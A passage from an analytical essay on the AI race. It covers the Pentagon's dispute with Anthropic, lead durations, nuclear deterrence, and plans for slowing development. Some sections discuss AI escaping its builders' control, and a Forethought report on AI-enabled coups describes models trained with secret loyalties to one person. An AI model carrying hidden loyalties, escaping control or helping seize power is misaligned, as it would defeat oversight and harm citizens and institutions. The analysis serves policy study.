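It is doubtful that the act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. The rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold, and the Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model with two sentences deleted from the contract. That reply would fail if the model refused a task, because Anthropic would have to retrain it. An official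 who fears that a company will sabotage its software also has little reason to order the company's engineers to change it.

No court has settled this, because the government threatened to use the act against Anthropic but did not. The threat still had some value, because other developers learned from it that they might not be able to refuse the government.

The military needs no special law to replace a developer that refuses a demand, so a refusal changes what the military can do only if enough other developers also refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other developers has a 70% chance of refusing and decides independently. The chance that all of them refuse is about 34% if there are three and about 6% if there are eight. A company that expects another developer to accept has less reason to lose money on a refusal that won't change the outcome.

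But developers don't decide independently, and solidarity can raise those odds. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms it had given OpenAI, but it still took the contract.

### What a developer can do to the state

Anthropic had leverage because its model was better or harder to remove. The senior official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

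By May, with eight other suppliers signed up, much of this advantage had gone. A new model, Mythos, restored some of it. In April Anthropic announced the model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and held talks with the White House about working together. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was handling it.

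According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement by opening Mythos 5.2 to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector, through a government cloud run by Amazon. Some organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. These are the organisations' own counts, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of the flaws were serious or how many have been fixed. But officials evidently find the model useful enough to keep buying from a company the Pentagon calls a risk.

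If a company can refuse military demands only while it has the best model, a developer with scruples has a reason to race. If it paused for safety work, it could lose both its lead and its freedom to act on its principles. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants several suppliers of similar quality so that it never again depends on one. That would put more competitors close to the front, which the basic race model associates with less care about safety.

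The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect safety work more directly. According to Mondaq, the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even without any interference after deployment. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the main ways to make it safe, though commanders also need to know that a system will respond. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Those suppliers have a financial reason to train their models to refuse less.

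AI developers may also publish fewer warnings about their models if those warnings can be used as evidence against them. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank allied with Trump urged the full court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models. Lin had already cited 38 people working in AI who feared that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

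### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2018 another developer, Google, decided to stop working on a Pentagon project and suffered no punishment. It was supplying software for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017 to use AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. After the press revealed the contract, about 4,000 employees signed a petition saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June the company said it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

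Google's refusal barely delayed the military. Other contractors took over, including Palantir, which supplies today's Maven Smart System. Google itself dropped its pledge not to work on weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it was one of the eight companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks.

Google left when its contract ended, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its conditions. Google's managers had given in to their staff over a contract that was tiny by the company's standards, and the Pentagon could find similar image-recognition software elsewhere. By 2026 the military relied far more on commercial AI, so losing a supplier did more harm and officials had more reason to deter others from leaving.

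The Maven case also suggests that a state can overcome a company's refusal without threats if it is willing to wait. Seven years of growing military AI budgets, and of watching competitors win the contracts, may have changed Google's policy as much as any order could have. Google's leaders also said, perhaps sincerely, that the world had changed and that democracies should lead in AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

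On 4 October 2026, five days after six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Gizmodo reported the appointment in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. Emil Michael is also one of the force's leaders. Given how the administration uses the term, the name isn't evidence of a military project to build superintelligence.

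Michael's place in it matters because, in the Anthropic dispute, he negotiated the contract and then wrote the assessment that declared the company a danger. Lin found that the Pentagon's rules required that assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary. An official who buys from developers, judges whether they are a threat and helps to lead national AI policy has several ways to press a company that says no. Clayton's position may give him the opposite incentive, since he oversees intelligence agencies that have their own reasons to want Anthropic's best model.

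## Whether the winner takes all, and who would then hold the power

For a few months in 2026, Anthropic had the model that the Pentagon found hardest to replace. Then the Pentagon signed up other suppliers. People who fear that an AI race will have a single winner expect a longer lead that would become a decisive advantage over every rival. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether a company founder or a military wins.

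The argument that the winner takes all starts with a project that gets slightly ahead. Its AI becomes good enough to do much of the research on the next AI, so the project improves faster than its rivals and its lead grows. Eventually its AI is so much better that its owner can overpower or dictate to everyone else. For this to happen, the project has to stay ahead until its AI can take over the research, keep that AI to itself, have enough chips to act on the AI's ideas, and turn better software into power over people with armies.

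### How long leads last

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

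Some of those changes may be statistical noise. In the index's July 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, but the margin of error for each runs from about 158 to about 170, so either could be the better model. The exact count of 17 is therefore doubtful, but a near-tie also means neither developer was far ahead.

Followers aren't far behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every top model in that time has been American. The American lead over China has lasted much longer than any one company's lead over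 its competitors.

The index can cover only models that outsiders can test. If the AI Futures Project is right that developers hold new capabilities back for three to nine months, a company could have a longer lead than outsiders know. The measured leads also come from a period when people did most of the research, so they may be a poor guide to a period when AI does it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

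Most of the numbers come from the developers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security.

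AI agents did less well in an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Writing code faster doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project as a whole speeds up by

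1/((1 − f) + f/k).

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times faster. If the 26% that Claude leads were a share of working time, and Claude did it instantly, Anthropic's research would go 1.35 times faster. Experiments also have to wait for chips, and better ideas don't increase the supply of chips.

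The index shows no clear acceleration so far. The best score rose by about 14 points between April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and scored 167, continuing the rise at about the same rate. AI may still be contributing a lot to progress, which might have slowed without it as the easier improvements ran out.

A large speed-up in research would make even a short lead very valuable. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart, each improving by 15 points a year on the index, so that the leader is about 4 points ahead. If the leader's AI then makes research ten times faster, the leader gains 37.5 points in the three months before its rival reaches the same stage. By comparison, the best score on the index rose by 35 points in about three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. If the AI only doubles the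 speed of research, the leader gains 7.5 points, roughly the present gap between closed and open-weight models.

So a three-month lead could be worth years of progress or hardly anything, depending on the size of the speed-up. Nobody has published evidence of a speed-up close to tenfold. The gap would also start closing once the leader ran short of chips or ideas, because its rival would still be only three months behind.

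### Theft and slow factories

A project can also lose its lead through theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that capable states may be able to steal a model's weights despite strict security. A thief with enough chips could then use the stolen model for its own research.

Theft is less useful if progress is very fast. At ten times the usual speed, a model stolen a month ago would be 12.5 points behind. The thief would need repeated access, or would have to steal the methods as well as the weights.

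The winner would also have to build the weapons its AI designs. The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed a chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody would still have to build factories, make thousands of small production decisions, and train a force to use the drones. People and organisations disagree about such decisions, and they would not stop disagreeing because the AI was clever. Fearon therefore suggests that the largest military advantage may go to whoever uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, which depends on politics as much as on technology.

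### Can AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon argues more broadly that even superintelligence wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's or China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI-driven boom that multiplied an enemy's wealth wouldn't remove that protection.

To overcome a nuclear arsenal, the winner would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly every weapon or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads and destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the attack would have only about a 37% chance of success. The defender can lower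 the odds further with decoys, random movements and command systems disconnected from outside networks.

A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and a desperate state might bring in small bombs the same way.

He allows one exception to his argument, an AI that could control people's minds, though he thinks such an AI is fanciful. He also admits that the countermeasures could be dangerous. For example, missiles that accept no instructions after launch are hard to hack but cannot be called back.

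*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. People speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect any particular breakthrough. The paper's more practical point is that governments might act on a fear of being disarmed even if the fear was mistaken.

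Timing is another weakness in Fearon's case. A state might need years to move its warheads or rebuild its command network, whereas the argument for a decisive advantage depends on a leap within months. But the attacker would also need time to build its sensors and weapons. A well-prepared nuclear state is probably safe from sudden conquest, while a state without nuclear weapons is much less safe.

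The limits Fearon describes on what a winner could do abroad would not protect its own country's citizens. A president can't threaten to use nuclear weapons against a company's headquarters in California, or against a general who has taken over the capital.

### Why winning might be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They think this would require superintelligence to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and to break nuclear deterrence. They argue that anyone who believes all this has strong reasons not to race.

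Their first reason is that a rival that held the same belief might start a war, attacking the data centres or chip factories before the AI was ready. The rival could also keep up by stealing the technology, and security good enough to prevent that would give it more reason to attack.

A state could avoid this dilemma only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would do, if the state could hide its project, or if the rivals expected to win. Katzke and Futerman argue that none of these conditions would help. If the rivals don't understand, there is no race. A project on that scale would probably show up in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Rivals who expect to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety work.

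The second reason is loss of control. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the state that built it if it escaped. The sudden leap in capability that makes the advantage decisive would also leave very little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race might destroy the democracy that the state had raced to protect.

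Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches this description only if the column player's payoff is read first.) A state therefore does better to race only if it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. In the RAND example the threshold was 36%, so the result depends heavily on how bad one thinks a race would be.

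In another of their examples, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. The argument against racing therefore persuades a government only if it is fairly confident that its rival will hold back, and that confidence depends on whether states can check on each other.

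War may also be less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity as hard to imagine. However, the bloc in second place attacked in quite a few of the Intelligence Rising games, though the players were not risking their own cities.

### What changes if a company wins

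Katzke and Futerman write mainly about states, but they include "the one company" among the possible holders of a superintelligence. Their reasoning about loss of control applies equally to a company, because an escaped AI would be just as dangerous whoever built it.

A foreign government would have good reason to fear a private American project, because the US government could seize the result. It would probably also find the project easier to steal from than a military programme. The developer's own government could stop it with a court order, with a police raid or by having its electricity cut off, and would have reason to take it over if it openly approached a decisive advantage.

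Katzke and Futerman argue that a state has no reason to race if its rivals don't take superintelligence seriously. A company, however, would still have commercial rivals, so it would keep going. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. A private project could therefore get a long way before any state tried to stop it.

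The objection to concentrated power is stronger against a company than against a state. An elected government that won the race could at least claim to act for its citizens, while a company's founder would have a mandate only from shareholders, and perhaps not from most of them.

### Who could stop a founder, and who could stop a general?

American law places different checks on a founder-controlled company and a military programme:

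| | Founder-controlled company | US military programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the person in charge? | No other shareholder or director, if the founder holds most of the votes | The president, whom voters or Congress can remove in turn |
| Who supplies the money? | Investors and customers | Congress |
| What can courts do? | Hear cases from shareholders, customers and regulators | Block unlawful acts, though they often defer on war and secrets |
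| Who can refuse to do the work? | Employees, who can resign | Soldiers, who must disobey clearly unlawful orders but can't just leave |
| Does it have its own armed force? | No | Yes |

A company's board is a weak check when the founder can replace it. Meta's other shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, so directors who opposed him on a serious matter could lose their seats. Courts are more independent, but company law mostly protects shareholders' money, and a race could be over before a case reached judgment. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion, partly because he had too much influence over the directors who approved it. Musk then moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas, and Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.

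Employees can have more power than directors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as it was entitled to do, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees might also use such a threat to stop a chief executive. If AI did most of the research, it would give them much less power.

The state remains the strongest check on a founder, who needs permits, electricity, imported chips and police protection. This check works only while officials understand what the company is doing and want to stop it.

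A military programme has more formal checks than a private project, but it also has the weapons. Its safeguards depend on people being willing to act, and an AI system that obeyed every order from its commander would carry out orders that a person might refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Legislators got past them and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had been ordered to drag the legislators out and had not done so.

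Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence to follow constitutional principles that its operators can't override, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. The appeals court's worry about Claude's refusals shows how difficult that would be to arrange, since commanders who rely on a model in battle don't want it to refuse orders, even if citizens who fear a coup want it to be able to.

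A military programme is formally more accountable than a founder, but it also has more force to misuse. This could change quickly if secrecy kept Congress from understanding the programme, or if the armed forces came to depend on a system that only one company could maintain.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has already come to depend on Elon Musk's company SpaceX. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, appealed to Musk on social media for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX switched it on within hours. Ukrainian soldiers soon used it to communicate, direct artillery and fly drones.

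That September Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, which had no coverage there, and Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson, his biographer, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to cut off existing coverage, then corrected this. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered Starlink shut off in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive that same September. It cited three people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

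Even on the undisputed facts, a private owner decided whether an army could carry out an attack, though no legislature, court or general had assigned him that decision. He may have prevented a dangerous escalation or spared ships that went on firing missiles at Ukrainian cities.

The American government partly dealt with the problem by becoming a customer. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had contracted SpaceX to provide Starlink for Ukraine. The contract formalised some of the service, but a private company still owned the satellites.

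Musk's power in this case came from being able to withhold a service, which is much weaker than the power to rule. It also depended on a years-long lead, because no other company had thousands of internet satellites in orbit. An AI developer that loses first place after seven weeks has much less to withhold, unless its model is so deeply built into military systems that replacing it takes months.

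### Seizing power with fewer people

Anyone who has tried to seize a modern state has needed help from soldiers, officials and workers, many of whom could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. It considers attempts by heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

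They describe three sources of danger. A leader could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that leader alone. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after other institutions adopted it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use its skills in planning, persuasion or cyberattack. An elected leader could use such help to weaken the courts and the opposition gradually, perhaps without deploying soldiers.

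No one has yet taken over a country in this way, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It also depends on AI reliably obeying its owner. Better ways to control AI would make an accidental disaster less likely but could make a deliberate seizure of power easier.

The US military mostly buys its AI models, so it relies on private developers, who have no weapons but can shape a model's loyalties. A founder could gain control of weapons by selling the military a model that is secretly loyal to the founder, and a president could compel a developer to build a model loyal to the president. A willing partnership between a developer and the military would be the hardest for anyone else to stop.

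Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and access to the most capable systems for several institutions at once. Shared access would give courts and legislatures AI of their own, but it would also let more people reach the model and create more copies that could be stolen.

### How the fear of one winner creates more competitors

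People who fear a single winner sometimes respond by entering the race. Emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that this fear was one reason for founding the company. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

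They launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit that promised to work for everyone's benefit. Musk contributed $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. In early 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what would happen if it won.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed far more money than donors would give, and discussed setting up a company, which Musk wanted to control. In an email that September, the researcher Ilya Sutskever objected that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. He also questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive.

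In early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake or folding OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board. Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publicise the emails that helped them, so the full correspondence might give a different impression. But the emails were written years before the case, so they are better evidence of the founders' motives than what they said in court.

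Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Each new developer made it less likely that one company would take everything, but in the basic race model, adding a developer also makes every competitor less careful.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of breaking their promise to keep it a non-profit. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

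The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the lawsuit was a tactic to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, and Musk denied it. He promised to appeal. About six weeks after the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the dispute. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's harassment counterclaims were still pending, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. Later that summer, International Business Times reported an appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

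## Ways to slow or end the race

Altman, Musk and Sutskever each responded to the fear of a single winner by founding another AI developer. Most plans for slowing the race instead try to reduce the number of competitors or hold them all to the same limit. Few cover both companies and armed forces. A law on private developers may leave military programmes unrestricted, and a treaty between states has little effect if those states can't control their own companies.

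### One national project

A centralised project would take over or merge the work of a country's developers under government direction. If three American developers are racing one foreign project, and all four have maximum enmity, the basic race model with µ at 1 gives a 75% chance of disaster. Merging the three American teams reduces it to 50%. They would no longer push each other to hurry, but they would still be racing the foreign project, and beating it would probably be the reason for the merger.

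Security is another argument for a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need their government's help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights.

She proposes seven safety features for such a project, drawing on interviews with specialists. Several are meant to get bad news quickly to people who can stop the work. Engineers would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. That factor was 2 in OpenAI's safety framework, 4 in Anthropic's and 6 in Google DeepMind's, so a 64-fold increase would trigger six, three and two reports respectively. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach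 the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Staff and leaders could trigger a pause. An engineer who objected anonymously would have a representative to argue the case, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it. Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, while a separate team estimated the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. The project would also track foreign progress, plan for crises such as a power grab by insiders, study ways to verify a treaty, and limit how much research AI could do by itself.

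Her most important proposal is for Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model or to let an existing one do more. That would be a stronger check than most company boards place on a founder. But the board would sometimes have to refuse a president who had launched the project in order to win. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had dropped out of the race, and no independent body had the power to stop it.

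A single project would also concentrate power. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon could turn to eight other suppliers. With only one project, the government would have no other supplier, and a researcher who resigned in protest would have nowhere else in the country to do the same work. If the project were classified, the board and a few members of Congress might be the only outsiders who understood it.

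Katzke and Futerman warn that a foreign government might attack the data centres of a US superintelligence project before it is finished, gambling that the fighting would stay limited. They point out that the United States could seek a general lead in technology without such a project. This would be less provocative, provided that Beijing could tell the difference.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning rapid development. She also thinks any plan to use a decisive advantage should avoid violence, leave rivals their sovereignty and give them no cause to retaliate. She admits that such a plan may be impossible, in which case she would put diplomacy first.

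### A limit on everyone's speed

A government could leave the developers separate but limit how fast they all advance. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effects of such a limit. The model covers the last stretch of development, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

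The companies go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any company destroys the prospects of all three, but each counts only its own part of the loss. Second, they compete for a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. In the model, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. The effort to arrive earlier is wasted for the companies as a group, since one of them will get the prize at any speed.

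Let V be the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole stretch). If all the companies slow down together, the month costs them only r, the rate at which they discount later profits. A common rule therefore slows them until

V = r.

A company that slows down alone gets credit for only 1/N of the reduction, where N is the number of companies. It also loses some of its chance of winning. Let κ be how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival and π be the prize's share of everything at stake. Racing companies stop slowing down where

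V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month and π at a half. With three companies, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25%. A racing company therefore rejects a month of delay unless the delay reduces the hazard 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the last stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
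| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest for the prize, each company free to choose | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% is almost a halt, but the companies still arrive after 69 months because, in the model, computing power doubles every six months. By then they have about 2,900 times as much as at the start.

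The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which had chosen them by judgment, and then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend 50% on capability. The 69 months is a result that depends on those inputs. If the race takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84 months. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

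If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the companies would not race at 50%, however strong the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than general estimates because it assumes a full-speed final stretch. That is reasonable, but anyone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to rely on the model's numbers.

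The share of the damage attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest or the shared-hazard problem is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%.

### Why one company's restraint achieves less

If one of the three companies adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. The other two companies are still competing with each other, and a disaster at either would ruin the careful company too.

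A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last either, because each would gain by secretly speeding up. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits this prediction, although its motives were mixed. A lasting limit would need penalties and a way to check how companies use their chips.

Companies that set such a limit themselves might break competition law. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered them legal advice on this risk. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A limit set by the government would reduce the legal risk but might still protect the leading company, which would stay ahead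 if every developer slowed by the same amount.

A common rule would concentrate power less than a centralised project, because developers would remain independent and customers, employees and the armed forces could still choose between them. But inspectors would need to see much of what developers now keep secret. Gan's model includes only domestic companies, so it doesn't cover how they would respond to a military programme or a foreign rival that ignored the rule.

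### Would publishing everything work?

In Gan's model, the companies would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, so working faster would not improve its chance of winning the prize. Its research would also advance all three companies together. Each would weigh a third of the extra danger against a third of the benefit of arriving earlier, the same balance as for the whole industry.

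This requires companies to publish all their findings immediately. Even a short delay gives the company that made the discovery a head start, and keeping research secret restores the reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who would receive the findings free.

A military programme would probably read everyone else's findings and publish none of its own, much as Celera downloaded the public Human Genome Project's sequences each morning. Full publication would therefore work better among companies than in a race that included a military. It would also spread dangerous knowledge, though publishing a discovery is less risky than publishing the weights of a model that uses it.

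### Checking on a foreign programme

A treaty could cover both kinds of competitor, because a government can sign on behalf of its armed forces and pass laws that bind its companies. The other governments in the treaty would still want proof that both were complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that this can be verified. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy, and that verification has worked in the past under such conditions.

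Their argument fits a secret state project better than private development. A company uses the same chips, buildings and researchers for a commercial model as it would for a military one, and a single training run can serve both purposes. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity from outside, but they would have to look inside to find out what the machines were doing. They might then learn methods that the company and its government both wanted to protect.

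Hastings-Woodhouse wants research on controls built into AI chips. For example, a chip could keep a tamper-proof record of how heavily its owner has used it, and inspectors could compare that record with what a state has declared. Few companies can make advanced chips, which helps. But the chips already in data centres don't have such controls, and better training methods may let a cheat get by with fewer chips each year.

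Inspections that worked would reduce secrecy between the two states, though they might also reveal how close the race was.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

States may need a reward for staying out of a race, especially if they are behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the weaker state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that promise not to seek nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

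The leader could offer the weaker state money to stop racing, but neither side could rely on the other to keep the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the weaker state could take the money and resume the race. If it paid in instalments, it would stop paying once its rival could no longer catch up. The weaker state would foresee this and refuse the deal.

Sharing knowledge solves the problem by keeping the weaker state close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. It also keeps the two sides from duplicating each other's discoveries and lets the weaker state avoid mistakes the leader has already made.

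According to the published abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. If the weaker state is far behind, the leader doesn't need to bargain for its restraint. If it is almost level, it presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but nobody knows whether that gap is within the range. The bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, which is encouraging for AI.

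The nuclear treaty gives the idea some support. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine held back. Protection by nuclear-armed allies was another reason. Critics argue that civilian help has sometimes spread the knowledge needed for weapons.

Such a bargain would be harder to write for AI. Inspectors can tell a reactor from a bomb, even though the two share some technology, but a general model that designs medicines may also write cyberweapons. Private developers also own most American knowledge of AI, so the government would have to pay or compel them to help a foreign competitor, and they would probably resist.

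Something similar already happens inside the United States. The Pentagon gets access to the developers' best models and doesn't train its own frontier model. This may be mainly because it lacks the money and researchers, and nobody designed it as an agreement to avoid a race. But if developers refused to supply the armed forces at all, a military programme would look more attractive.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

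Some strategists would rely on threats. In March 2025 Alexandr Wang, who had recently urged President Trump to win "the AI War", published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. They argued against an American Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would respond while it was under way.

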